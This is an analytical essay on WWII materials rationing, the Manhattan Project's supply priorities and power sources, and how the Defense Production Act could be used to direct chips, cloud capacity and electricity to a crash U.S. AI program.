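6. The mills filled the orders and reported their shipments to the Board. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

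In the 1,000-ton mill example, the Board might give the Navy tickets for 400 tons, the Army 350 and everyone else 250. If the Navy wanted 600 tons, it would have to decide which ships to delay. Under ratings, it could have placed 600 tons of top-rated orders and left the mill to deal with the conflict. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, considers this the most important change. Ratings no longer affected deliveries of the three metals, and all approved programs had an equal claim on their allotted supply.

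The tickets also tied metal to a date. The U.S. Naval Institute (1943) described the purpose of allocation as delivery "at the right time, and not before the right time". A shipyard could no longer use an old rating to claim steel for a hull it would not start until the following year.

Manufacturers of common products such as bolts and electric motors could not easily trace their output to one weapon, so they got allotments directly from the Board. According to Gropman, officials also divided the metals by type, with separate allotments for 13 types of carbon steel, 10 of alloy steel and 21 of aluminum.

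The Controlled Materials Plan was in some ways a retreat from central control. Under the earlier Production Requirements Plan, which covered a much longer list of materials, including many chemicals, the Board made the decisions about individual plants. Under the new plan, the agencies divided the metal among contractors, who divided it among their suppliers. Landon-Lane and Rockoff see this as an admission that detailed planning had not worked.

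### Bottlenecks in valves and motors

The plan did not solve the shortage of components. There might be enough steel for a quarter's ships but too few valves or motors to finish them. Suppliers still filled orders for these parts by rating, so the problem of too many top-rated orders remained.

In February 1943 the Board issued an order that let it approve delivery schedules for the scarcest components. In June it added a voluntary Component Scheduling Plan, under which contractors told each supplier which project its parts were for and when the project needed them. The Board made the procedure compulsory in September, but the paperwork and delay made it unworkable, so the Board simplified it in February 1944.

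The bottleneck for AI chips has already moved from packaging to memory. A state that rationed both could still end up with accelerators sitting idle until electrical transformers arrived.

### What happened to the steel

For the last quarter of 1943, the agencies requested 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, about 27% more than the expected supply of 15.4 million tons. The Board allotted 16.9 million tons according to Landon-Lane and Rockoff's text, or 16.7 million according to their table. The table below uses their figures for three of the metals.

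| Fourth quarter of 1943 | Requested | Expected supply | Allotted | Passed on to prime contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel, million short tons | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.9 | 15.9 |
| Copper, million pounds | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminum, million pounds | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

The War Production Board allotted about 10% more steel than it expected the mills to make, to make up for allotments that agencies and contractors would not use. The Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) explains that an agency might find its chosen factories short of workers or equipment, or might change its program too late to use the metal elsewhere. The Board's staff may also have wanted to keep pressure on the mills to produce as much as possible.

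The requests are a poor measure of the shortage because each agency expected a cut and asked for more than it needed. An aircraft office in Dayton, Ohio, seems to have kept two sets of books for some aluminum products so it could overstate its needs to the Board without reducing its aircraft plans. Officials took two quarters to match the office's stated requirements to production. Under a similar scheme for AI chips, cloud companies and government laboratories would have reason to exaggerate, and officials would need independent information about what each could install and power.

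Landon-Lane and Rockoff take the unused tickets as evidence that metal was no longer very scarce, since companies desperate for steel would have used every ticket they could get. Production figures support this. Copper output peaked in June 1943, aluminum in October 1943 and steel in March 1944. Output then fell because orders fell, not because the mills lacked capacity. By the second quarter of 1944 the Board could meet all military requests for the three metals.

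This evidence is stronger for aluminum and copper than for steel. Agencies allotted only 88% of the expected aluminum supply, while their allotments of carbon steel to prime contractors were still 3% above supply. Carbon steel remained the main limit on programs in early 1944, and steel plate was scarce enough to need special quotas.

### Eight months to start, and a shortage of staff

The plan took partial effect on April 1, 1943, and became compulsory on July 1, eight months after the announcement. The War Production Board spent part of that time training its own staff, military officials and businessmen in special schools. Landon-Lane and Rockoff searched Eberstadt's files on the plan to see why it took so long. The files dealt almost entirely with staffing. Few people understood how to control materials, and few of them wanted to move to Washington full time.

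The Board had already grown from 6,000 employees in January 1942 to 18,000 six months later, according to a history that Gropman cites. Gropman writes that the Controlled Materials Plan required many thousands of people. The Board's leadership was unstable. Charles Wilson, the head of General Electric, ran production scheduling at the Board, and his work overlapped with Eberstadt's control of materials. Nelson forced Eberstadt out in February 1943, before the plan had taken effect.

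Eight months of preparation is a long time for a crash AI program. At 2026 growth rates, the amount of AI compute added worldwide each quarter would rise by more than 80% in that time. Modern software would speed up the accounting, and there are fewer products to track. But the wartime planners had already spent two years learning which companies used which materials, and a government without that experience could easily need as long as they did. The United States returned to controls of this kind in the Korean War.

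### Did the plan increase output?

The most influential account was Eliot Janeway's 1951 book *The Struggle for Survival*, which claimed that the plan "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". Janeway pointed out that munitions output had nearly doubled, from just over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943. In 1959 the Army's official historian, R. Elberton Smith, compared the plan's launch with D-Day. Many later historians repeated this view, including Hugh Rockoff himself in a 1984 book.

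Gropman also thinks the plan worked well, because it let the Board control what factories built by releasing or withholding metal. But this is evidence that the plan gave officials control, which is easier to show than an increase in production.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested the claim about production with monthly data, because annual figures cannot separate the first half of 1943, when the plan was voluntary or not yet in force, from the second half. The War Production Board's monthly index of munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak by July 1943. If the plan caused all the later growth, it raised output by about 16% from its July level. Kuznets's separate estimates show that real war output grew by only 2.3% between the second and fourth quarters of 1943.

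The two economists then tested for structural breaks, which are dates when the trend in a series changes by more than chance would explain. They found no sign that total munitions output grew faster when the plan began. Its trend broke in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and again in December 1943. The index rose by about 0.65 points a month before the first break and by 4.35 points a month between the two, then fell by 0.77 points a month. Ammunition was the only category whose growth sped up between the two breaks, in February 1943, before any part of the plan was in force. Growth in gun output slowed in January 1943.

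A further test provides much weaker evidence than the timing of the increase. It compared monthly growth before and after the plan, allowing for the number of unemployed workers, since output is easier to raise when many people need jobs. The estimated effect was a gain of 1.2 percentage points a month, but the margin of error included both a loss of about 4 points and a gain of more than 6, so the result is consistent with either a useless plan or a very useful one.

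Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that the plan's announcement in November 1942 changed companies' behavior before it took effect, because the Board had little credibility by then and news of future rationing would have encouraged companies to hoard steel. They also doubt that the plan kept output from collapsing after it reached its high level in 1943, because factories with trained workers and reliable suppliers can usually keep going as long as orders continue. This second argument is reasonable, but it leaves some doubt because shortages had stopped many production lines in 1942. Still, metal output fell after 1943, when orders declined, which makes another such crisis seem unlikely.

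The index also cannot show whether the mix of weapons improved, because it counts each item at a fixed price whether or not the armed forces needed it. The worst problem in 1942 was that the country made too many of some weapons and too few of the parts and weapons that had to go with them. The plan might therefore have been valuable even if total output did not increase. The historian Alan Milward suggested in 1977 that without the plan there would not have been enough steel for landing craft.

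Shipyard records provide a limited check on whether the plan improved efficiency. Output per hour at the Maritime Commission's yards rose by about 12% between July 1943 and its first peak a few months later. Landon-Lane and Rockoff treat this as the most the plan could have contributed, and think longer production runs explain most of it. Steel stocks at the yards fell to a low in August 1943 but then rose again. If the plan had permanently improved how the yards managed stocks, they should have stayed low.

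No one seems to have published a direct reply to Landon-Lane and Rockoff. The closest recent debate concerns wartime productivity. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, found that total factor productivity in manufacturing, which measures output against labor and capital together, fell by 1.4% a year after 1941. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, accepts that wartime production was no miracle and attributes it to hard work and a great deal of spending. This fits the view that the government got more weapons mainly by using more people, factories and materials. It does not show whether the Controlled Materials Plan helped, because productivity might have fallen even further without the plan.

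### Time to build as the rival explanation

Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that weapons output rose when it did mainly because factories take time to build. Companies also had to install machines, train workers and learn to make unfamiliar products. By about the end of 1942, before the Controlled Materials Plan began, the country had finished most of its new aircraft, ammunition, steel and aluminum plants.

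Their figures on employment and output per worker show how fast this happened:

| Month | Munitions workers, millions | Output per worker (September 1943 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | 6.1 | 27 |
| September 1942 | 8.4 | 79 |
| September 1943 | 10.2 | 100 |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough measure of total output. It quadrupled between September 1941 and September 1942, while the priority system was breaking down, and rose by about half the next year. Bad ratings caused waste and stopped production lines, and output might have grown faster without them, but they did not prevent the largest increase of the war.

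Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilization to the California gold rush. The government offered high prices and paid for factories, and companies and workers rushed to take advantage. Corporate profits after tax rose from $6.1 billion in 1939 to $9.0 billion in 1942, in 1939 prices. The aluminum company Alcoa had been slow to expand but tripled production between 1941 and 1943, after the government offered contracts with good profits and little risk.

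The comparison gives too little weight to orders restricting civilian production. The Board issued about 400 orders that prohibited the use of scarce materials in certain products, such as chrome trim on cars, and about 350 that limited or banned the manufacture of civilian goods. Most of these orders date from 1942. According to *Defensive War*, they made companies more eager to take military contracts by making it harder to produce their usual goods. The orders required no requests, quotas or tickets, so officials could use them long before they had a rationing system ready.

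A ban helps most when a factory needs little change to make the product the state wants. Army trucks came straight from civilian production lines, and combat and motor vehicles were the only category in which Landon-Lane and Rockoff found no jump in growth after Pearl Harbor. Aircraft and ships needed new or rebuilt factories, and their growth accelerated in January 1942. A crash AI program could likewise take finished accelerators from existing production lines, but extra memory factories and power plants would have to be built, so the program would have to start paying for them years before it needed them.

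## How the atomic bomb project got its materials and electricity

The Manhattan Project bought its materials under the same priority system that broke down elsewhere in 1942. According to an Army memorandum from May 1944, the project had received almost everything by the dates it wanted. Its two largest sites were Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. More than 55,000 railroad carloads of materials and equipment went to Tennessee alone.

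The Army ran the work through an engineering office called the Manhattan District, and General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942. The Manhattan District (1947) devoted a volume of its internal history to priorities and attached many of the original orders. The orders are better evidence than the volume's conclusions, because the district was judging its own work.

### An ordinary rating for the project and a special one for single orders

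In July 1942 the Army and Navy Munitions Board gave the project an AA-3 rating, the same as other war construction. The ratings then were, from highest to lowest, AAA, AA-1, AA-2, AA-2X and AA-3. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had reserved AA-1 and AA-2 for programs such as landing craft, aircraft, rubber and high-octane gasoline, and did not let construction projects use them. A high rating would also have shown suppliers that an unexplained building project mattered more than the others. The project's rating therefore rose only when that of other construction did, to AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 in July 1944.

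The project's AA-3 priority rating was too low for many orders, so Groves wanted the power to rate individual orders higher. On September 19, 1942, two days after his appointment, he brought Donald Nelson of the War Production Board a letter to sign that granted this power. According to Y-12's *General Groves takes charge*, a short history from one of the Oak Ridge uranium plants, Groves had written the letter himself, and Nelson signed it after Groves threatened to go to President Roosevelt. A week later the Army authorized the district to give an AAA rating to any item it could not otherwise get in time. No other agency had this power. One liaison officer in Washington issued all the district's AAA ratings and had to report each one within 24 hours.

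Groves soon asked to use a lower rating as well. Early in 1943 the district needed about $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but more than 80% of the orders at the five plants involved were already rated AA-1. An AA-3 order could not get a place in the schedule, and AAA was higher than necessary. The Army let Groves assign AA-1 to single orders, provided he always used the lowest rating that would secure delivery.

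The AAA rating kept its value because few orders had it. Between October 1942 and March 1946 the district used it for about $77 million of goods, roughly 4% of the project's total cost of about $2 billion. From October 1944 through February 1945, the district accounted for $9 million of the AAA ratings issued, the rest of the Army for $5 million and all other users for $8 million. The total of $22 million was less than 0.1% of war production, as American factories were making about $5 billion of munitions a month.

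### Directives, and what they could not do

A high rating did not always move an order forward. In February 1943 the War Production Board began freezing the schedules of plants that made scarce items, so that new ratings could not disrupt them. The district then needed a directive from the Board to get an earlier delivery date from one of these plants. The summary of the district's history reports hundreds of these directives, but the main text reports several thousand. The higher figure is more likely, because steel mills and foundries alone received about 1,200, and one office of the Board handled more than a thousand others.

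From May 1944, the district could mark a request as an emergency. Army representatives at the Board then had 24 hours to get it approved. If they failed, they had to appeal to a higher authority and try to win within another 24 hours.

Directives were narrower than ratings, which a contractor could pass down to suppliers. In October 1944 the Board ordered the Weston Electrical Instrument Corporation in New Jersey to fill the project's orders by agreed dates, regardless of its other orders, but did not let the company pass the directive on to its suppliers. In January 1945 the Board gave Oak Ridge an industrial truck that a paper company was due to receive in February and moved the paper company to Oak Ridge's place in the March schedule, delaying its truck by one month.

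AAA ratings and overriding directives did not always get equipment made on time. Allis-Chalmers, a machinery maker, ran a government-owned plant that made blowers and electrical equipment for one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. Production was late in July 1943 and again in March 1944. The Board froze delivery schedules, and in April 1944 the district put AAA ratings on nearly $10 million of the orders. Production was still behind in July, and an overriding directive did not fix it. Company, Army, Navy and shipping officials then met in Milwaukee and agreed that the plant needed more machinists. In August the Board ordered about 300 machinists to move there from the company's main works.

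The ratings could do little at this plant because it was already working entirely for the project and had no other customers' orders to delay. The same would be largely true of a factory that already makes high-bandwidth memory only for AI accelerators.

Too many high ratings also caused trouble within the project. In the spring of 1944 the Thordarson Electric Company in Chicago, which made transformers and filters, had more than 100 AAA orders from different parts of the project. Each contractor and Army officer told the company that his job was the most important in the war. The district ended the confusion by scheduling nearly everything the plant made for about a year. A crash AI program with dozens of sites could create the same problem at a transformer factory, even if no other program had a top rating.

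The project took nearly all the available capacity for some parts. In the summer of 1944 it reserved about 95% of the alloy-steel machining capacity at the Duriron Company, a valve maker in Dayton, Ohio. Duriron also had orders for the high-octane gasoline, ammunition and tire programs, and officials met many times to settle the conflicts. The project's orders for metal bellows tied up the whole bellows industry, including the Fulton Sylphon Company in Knoxville, Tennessee. The district put a representative in Fulton Sylphon's factory for eight months and another in Duriron's for about a year. The one at Duriron helped with scheduling, materials, production equipment, labor and draft deferments.

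### Silver, used machines and smaller requests

The project could often avoid taking goods from other programs. One Oak Ridge plant used very large electromagnets to separate uranium atoms by weight, and their coils needed so much copper that they would have seriously interfered with the production of artillery shells. The project instead asked the Treasury to lend it silver from the government's reserves, since silver conducts electricity slightly better than copper. The first estimate was 6,000 tons, but the total rose to about 14,700.

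Making the coils from copper instead of silver would have taken about 13,000 tons, which would have had to come from weapons programs that were also short of copper. The Treasury was not using the silver for anything else.

The district also acquired about 4,000 used machine tools, along with 5,000 new ones. Early in 1944 the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the bomb, needed 70 machine tools at once, but manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. The liaison office learned that the Navy was canceling aircraft contracts at the Brewster factory on Long Island. It stationed an officer in the plant to stop other agencies from removing the tools, kept Army trucks waiting outside, and got all 70. On another occasion it collected 80,000 pounds of stainless steel by buying two, three or four pieces at a time from warehouses around the country.

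Before asking Washington for a higher rating, a field officer had to name the orders that would be delayed and estimate the length of each delay. He had to give a specific delivery date rather than "as soon as possible." If only one bolt was holding up an engine, he was supposed to request the rating only for the bolt.

These rules did not fully work. Contractors and scientists knew they were working on the country's most important project and expected someone to get them whatever they needed. Research, construction and production ran at the same time, which led to many last-minute orders. The War Production Board and the Army's production staff constantly complained that these orders disrupted factories and delayed other programs. In January 1944 Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson told Nelson that the project's needs had not been large enough to interfere seriously with other important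 programs. But Patterson was asking Nelson to reaffirm the project's priority, and the district's history does not give a total for the delays the project caused.

Steel, copper and aluminum were easier to get. The project got all it needed under the Controlled Materials Plan, but its plans changed so often that it needed emergency allotments in many quarters and returned surpluses at the end.

Secrecy also made it harder to protect the project's suppliers. In the winter of 1944-45, severe cold caused a shortage of natural gas in the Midwest. The War Production Board had ranked factories to decide which would lose their gas first, but it ranked several of the project's suppliers too low because it did not know how important they were. The district had to arrange urgent inspections to get them reclassified.

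### Power from public dams

The Manhattan District needed the Oak Ridge site to have electricity, water, transportation, land and labor. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that ran dams and power plants in the region, could supply the electricity. Because TVA's Norris Dam was 16 miles upstream, planners were also confident that the site would have plenty of cooling water and would not flood.

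TVA's other major wartime customer was Alcoa, which had the world's largest aluminum plant nearby. Smelters use electricity to separate aluminum from oxygen, so aircraft production needed a lot of power. In 1942 TVA sold about 6 billion kilowatt-hours, more than 4 billion of them for war production, and delivered far more to Alcoa than its contracts required.

Wartime agencies also got more power from existing dams by linking them. One reservoir can hold water while another releases more, and coal plants can make up the shortfall when rivers are low. In 1941 Alcoa gave the government its Fontana dam site in an agreement that combined the company's power resources with TVA's. The wartime article *America will win the battle of Kilowatts* describes a connected system in the Northwest that included the Grand Coulee and Bonneville dams on the Columbia River.

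TVA was also building quickly, finishing Cherokee Dam in 16 months and Douglas Dam in just over 12, largely to supply aluminum production. Its capacity grew from 1,493 megawatts in November 1942 to 2,507 megawatts in August 1945. By mid-1945 the lines at Oak Ridge could deliver up to 310 megawatts, less than a third of that increase. TVA had started much of this construction before the Army chose Oak Ridge, so the bomb project benefited from power plants that the government was already building to produce aluminum for aircraft. Aluminum output peaked in October 1943, just before Oak Ridge began to use large amounts of electricity, and its decline may have freed more power.

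Besides using TVA electricity, the project built its own coal-fired power plant at Oak Ridge, with a capacity of 238 megawatts, compared with 132 megawatts at Norris Dam. According to the K-25 Atomic History Center's *Power House Area / S-50*, workers began building the first boiler in October 1943, and the first turbine was in service by April 15, 1944.

Hanford got electricity from the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sold power from the Columbia River dams. Even a short power interruption there would have been disastrous. In September 1944 the War Production Board ordered Bonneville to supply the site first in an emergency, "in preference to deliveries to any other customers, regardless of contractual obligations." The order applied only within the limits of existing equipment, and Bonneville never had to use it.

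A similar order would have little effect on other users as long as the grid had enough spare capacity. But an AI program might not need guaranteed power like Hanford's, because operators can save a training run's progress and pause it during peak hours.

### Did Oak Ridge use one-seventh of the nation's electricity?

Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District for most of the war, wrote in his 1987 autobiography that Oak Ridge used one-seventh of the electricity generated in the United States. *Oak Ridge Wayside*, a National Park Service sign at the site, repeats the claim. If it were true, the bomb project would have had to take power from users across the country.

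*Kilowatts to Kilotons*, by the physicist Reed, uses records to work out how much of the country's electricity Oak Ridge consumed. Oak Ridge's highest sustained use was in August 1945, when all its facilities consumed about 200 million kilowatt-hours. National generation averaged about 272.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year from 1943 to 1945, or 22.7 billion a month, so Oak Ridge's share was about 0.9%. The share would have been less than 2% even if the 200 million did not include the project's own power plant and that plant ran at full capacity all month.

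One-seventh of national generation would also have averaged about 4,400 megawatts, far more than TVA's entire capacity. Reed suspects Nichols was thinking of TVA, since 310 megawatts was about 12%, or one-eighth, of its capacity.

The corrected estimate for Berg and Ho's national AI project, 18.5 gigawatts, is about 3.7% of average American generation, four times the share Oak Ridge used. Supplying all of it to one site in Texas would take about 10% of the state's generating capacity, similar to Oak Ridge's share of TVA. Wartime planners could supply that much to Oak Ridge because TVA, a single public agency, ran the region's power system and was already expanding it.

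### Why chips would be harder

Most of the goods the bomb project needed were common industrial products, and it took only a small share of the supply. Where it took most of an industry's output, as with bellows, the industry was small. A crash AI program would need a large share of a few products that many other buyers also want. Berg and Ho's 27 million H100 equivalents would be nearly all the accelerators likely to be running in the United States at the end of 2026. A priority rating that covered most of an industry's output could not be a rare exception, as the AAA rating was.

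Substitutes would also be harder to find for an AI program. In the bomb project, silver worked at least as well as copper, and a used lathe could do the job of a new one. An AI program could use older accelerators or slower memory, but it would then need more chips and electricity to do the same work.

The atomic bomb project competed with shipyards and aircraft factories for parts, but no private company was trying to build the same weapon. AI companies, by contrast, already buy the accelerators a national program would need, and for the same purpose. A priority order for chips would therefore mostly take them from other AI developers. If those developers were part of the program, much of the gain would come from pooling their computers, and the order would add little.

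The district also placed representatives at the Duriron and Fulton Sylphon factories, and the War Production Board could order Allis-Chalmers to move its machinists. American officials today could intervene in similar ways at a transformer plant in Ohio, but not at a foreign memory-chip factory.

Political support mattered most when two urgent programs needed the same thing. Roosevelt ordered in December 1942 that the project should again have the highest priority, and Truman confirmed his support on taking office. In May 1945 only the Manhattan District and certain aircraft carriers had the top urgency rating for labor, and the district came first if they conflicted. A president could issue a similar order for an AI program, but people who lost chips or power would be more likely to fight it in peacetime. An ordinary priority rating would not conceal a program that took most of the country's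 accelerators, because every other large buyer would notice the missing deliveries.

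## What American law allows in 2026

General Groves worked under wartime statutes that let the government take property outright. A president who started a crash AI program in December 2026 would rely mainly on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. Three of its seven original titles survive. Title I covers priority ratings and allocation, Title III covers funding for new production capacity, and Title VII contains definitions and several smaller powers. Most of these powers expire on December 11, 2026 unless Congress extends them again.

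### Who has to accept an order

The Defense Production Act of 1950, as amended, lets the President give priority to any order he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and require anyone he finds capable of filling such an order to accept it. Employment contracts are exempt, so a crash program could use the Act to claim a company's chips but not to draft its researchers.

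A military AI program would easily count as national defense, because the definition covers military and energy production, homeland security, space and "any directly related activity." President Obama delegated the powers to cabinet departments in Executive Order 13603 of 2012. A secretary must first determine in writing that a program promotes national defense, and for military programs that is the Secretary of Defense.

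There are only two ratings today, DO and DX. According to *Priorities and Allocations*, a part of the federal purchasing rules, DO orders take precedence over unrated orders, and DX orders take precedence over both. Orders with the same rating rank equally. The Pentagon reserves DX for a short list of programs that the Secretary of Defense or his deputy has approved. An AI program's DO orders would have no priority over routine DO orders for trucks and ammunition, so officials would probably seek a DX rating for it.

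Suppliers with too many equally rated orders now schedule them by required delivery date, and use the date each order was received only to break ties. This change should reduce the waste that ratings caused in 1942. The rules also forbid buyers to ask for delivery earlier than they need it.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) sets out when a supplier may refuse:

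| Supplier's situation | What the supplier does |
|---|---|
| Can meet the date by delaying unrated customers | Must accept |
| Cannot meet the date at all | Must refuse that date and offer the earliest possible one |
| Could fill a DO order on time only by delaying rated orders already accepted | Must refuse that date and offer the earliest possible one |
| The buyer will not accept the supplier's regular terms of sale | May refuse |
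| Does not sell the product or cannot perform the service | May refuse |
| Makes the product only for its own use and has sold none for two years | May refuse |

A supplier has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. In an emergency the buyer can shorten this to as little as six hours. The supplier must then use the same rating to buy the parts it needs, so the rating passes down the supply chain as it did in 1942. But a supplier needs special permission to use a rating for production equipment, so a fab with rated chip orders could not automatically get priority on new machines.

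Suppliers may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. However, the Act bars the President from capping prices unless Congress approves wage and price controls by joint resolution, so a crash program would pay whatever the market price had become. Anyone who willfully breaks the rules of Title I faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, the same maximum as under the Controlled Materials Plan. The fine would be too small to deter Nvidia, but the prison term might deter its managers.

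### Controlling a whole market

Title I also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities. To control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market," he must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. He must also find that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship.

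The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the text of the Defense Production Act requires them only for control of a civilian market. An ordinary rated order does not need them. Whether a crash program needed them would depend on how much of the supply it took. Orders for a tenth of Nvidia's output would leave the market working much as before, but orders for nine tenths would amount to control, and a careful White House would make the findings first. They would not be hard to justify for accelerators or high-bandwidth memory.

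The Act also prohibits hoarding. Once the President designates a material as scarce, nobody may accumulate more of it than their business reasonably requires. If he designated accelerators, officials could challenge a company for storing chips for data centers it had not yet built. Those chips would be the easiest to redirect because nobody would be using them.

### The separate energy provision

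Section 101(c) lets the President prioritize or allocate materials, equipment and services to maximize domestic energy supplies. He must find that they are scarce, critical and essential to producing or conserving energy or building energy facilities, and that the work could not reasonably go ahead without the order. The provision requires no link to defense. Turbines and transformers for a power plant beside a data center would probably qualify, but the servers inside the data center would not.

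A 1975 energy law keeps this power in force after the Act expires, unless Congress expressly ends it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four sections of the Act that do not expire, and the energy provision is not among them.

The law is less clear about electricity. Congress designated energy a strategic and critical material but specified that this gives the President no new authority to allocate electricity or set its price. Government lawyers could still rely on the general allocation power, and the Energy Department has its own priority rules, which Lexaris reproduces. Emergency orders to keep power plants running are issued under a different law.

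### Can the government claim cloud capacity and data centers?

The text of the Defense Production Act favors the government. The priority power applies to "contracts or orders" of any kind, and the allocation power covers materials, services and facilities. The Act defines facilities to include almost every building except farms, places of worship and private homes, as well as services related to a building's use. Data centers fit that definition, and cloud computing is a service on any ordinary reading. According to Vanderbilt University's *Civilian Mobilization Under the Defense Production Act*, Joel Dodge argued in September 2024 that the executive branch could use the Act to acquire chips and other hardware for a public cloud.

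A rated order for cloud capacity would look much like a normal contract. It might require 100,000 accelerators for 100 days from March 1. A cloud company that rents out such machines would have to accept the order and move other tenants if necessary. The exception for products that companies make for their own use would limit this obligation. If a company has sold some of those products, it must accept rated orders only up to the quantity or share it sold in the past two years.

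If a company rents out 60 of every 100 accelerators and trains its own models on the other 40, a rated order could claim the 60, and outside customers would bear all the losses. Google's cloud business gets about half of the company's machine learning compute, so rated orders might have been able to claim about 2 million of the 4 million H100 equivalents Google owned at the end of 2025. A company that had never rented out its accelerators could refuse rated orders altogether, although the Commerce Department can override these exceptions.

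Allocation could reach further. *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, lets officials issue set-asides and allotments as well as directives. A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders, and an allotment limits how much of something may go to a particular use. A 30% set-aside of the 11.5 million H100 equivalents running in the United States at the end of 2025 would have yielded about 3.5 million, twice as many as OpenAI had.

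The main argument against such an order is that it would resemble a seizure. In 1950 Congress put the power to take property, with compensation, in a separate title, which it later let lapse. If Title I already allowed the government to occupy a company's data center for three years, the separate title would have had much less purpose. Courts have also become wary of presidents who find broad new powers in old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic importance.

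The government could reply that Congress named facilities in the text, and that under a set-aside the owner still runs the building and is paid for its use. No court seems to have decided the question. Rated orders for capacity that companies already rent out look fairly safe. Setting aside part of a cloud company's machines is defensible, but an order giving the program an entire site for years would probably be challenged in court.

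Customers who lost their computing time would have little recourse. A permanent section of the Act protects companies from damages when they break a contract to comply with a government order. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), Omnia had a valuable contract to buy steel plate from a mill, but the government requisitioned the mill's entire output for 1918. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel and not Omnia's contract, so it owed Omnia nothing.

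Title VII instead lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors, who then have a defense against antitrust claims. AI companies could use such an agreement to share compute or divide up experiments. The section that allows these agreements is permanent too, and it is a better fit than Title I for the kind of voluntary merger that Aschenbrenner predicted.

### Fabs abroad

An American priority rating binds companies in the United States, including the four largest designers of AI chips, but not factories in Taiwan or South Korea. If Nvidia received a DX order, it would have to supply the program with finished accelerators before any other customer, wherever TSMC had made them. Washington could therefore redirect most of the world's accelerators without any power over the foreign fabs.

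The US government could not force fabs abroad to produce more. TSMC could decline to make extra wafers for Nvidia, and SK Hynix could keep its memory for other buyers. TSMC's Arizona plant has to obey American orders like any other US factory, but its chips still need memory and packaging, most of which come from Asia.

The Pentagon has tried to get priority from foreign suppliers through Security of Supply Arrangements, in which each government promises to encourage its companies to put the other's defense orders first. By the end of 2024 Japan, South Korea (home to two of the three big memory makers) and the Netherlands (home to ASML) had signed one, but Taiwan had not. The arrangements are not legally binding, and companies choose whether to take part. They might help the Pentagon get a few thousand chips for a missile program, but SK Hynix is very unlikely to abandon its largest customers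 because of one.

Canada is a special case, because its government has long worked with Washington to put American ratings on orders to Canadian suppliers. That would help more with metals or electrical equipment than with chips.

### Money under Title III

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the President offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and purchase commitments of up to ten years. The government can also install its own equipment in private factories. During a crash program, it might buy new winding machines and install them in a transformer maker's plant.

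The recipients must normally be in the United States or Canada, or in some cases Britain or Australia, so a new memory factory in South Korea would not qualify. For each grant or purchase, the President must determine that the product is essential to national defense, that industry would not supply it in time without help, and that this is the most cost-effective way to get it. Congress must approve purchases and similar aid above $50 million for any one shortage.

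The President can waive that limit, which otherwise looks prohibitive for a program in which one data center can cost $32 billion. A declared national emergency is enough, as is his own finding that a shortage would severely impair national defense. The Congressional Research Service notes that presidents have used the waiver regularly. President Trump used it for a series of energy projects in April 2026.

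Appropriations are the main constraint. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, $10 billion of it for the pandemic. The Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027, mostly for minerals, chemicals, weapons and other military needs. Even if Congress approved that sum and the Pentagon spent it all on AI, it would be an eighth of the $244 billion a year in Berg and Ho's estimate. The government must also return any uncommitted balance above $750 million to the Treasury at the end of each year, not counting that year's new money, though this would matter little to a program that spent its money quickly.

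### What remains of requisition

Congress formally repealed the Defense Production Act's lapsed requisition title in 2009, though Berg and Ho, among others, think the act still allows requisition.

Older laws still allow some seizures. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* lists three alongside the Act as legal grounds for rated orders:

- Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the President order goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or for the nuclear weapons program. If the company refuses, the government may take over the plant and run it, and must pay fair compensation. The law does not require a war.
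- An industrial mobilization law, long numbered section 2538 of title 10 of the United States Code, gives the President a similar power during a war or when one is imminent.
- A First World War statute lets him order ships and war material, and seize factories, in time of war.

All three laws apply when a company refuses to supply something the government has ordered. They do not let the President take a working data center simply because he wants it. Section 18 comes closest to a peacetime seizure power, but a program that also served civilian science or private AI companies would have trouble meeting its "exclusively" requirement.

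The government can also use eminent domain to buy land and buildings from unwilling owners, if Congress has authorized the purchase and provided the money. This could help it get a site for a data center or a route for a power line, but it would be a clumsy way to get servers, which tenants often own and can remove.

In 1952 President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The Selective Service Act and the original Title II of the Defense Production Act allowed some seizures at the time, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either. The decision would make it hard for a president to seize data centers by claiming a general power to protect national security.

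### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's contract ruled out using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Hegseth gave the company a few days to accept all lawful uses. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk instead of invoking the Act. That designation is meant to keep unreliable suppliers out of military systems.

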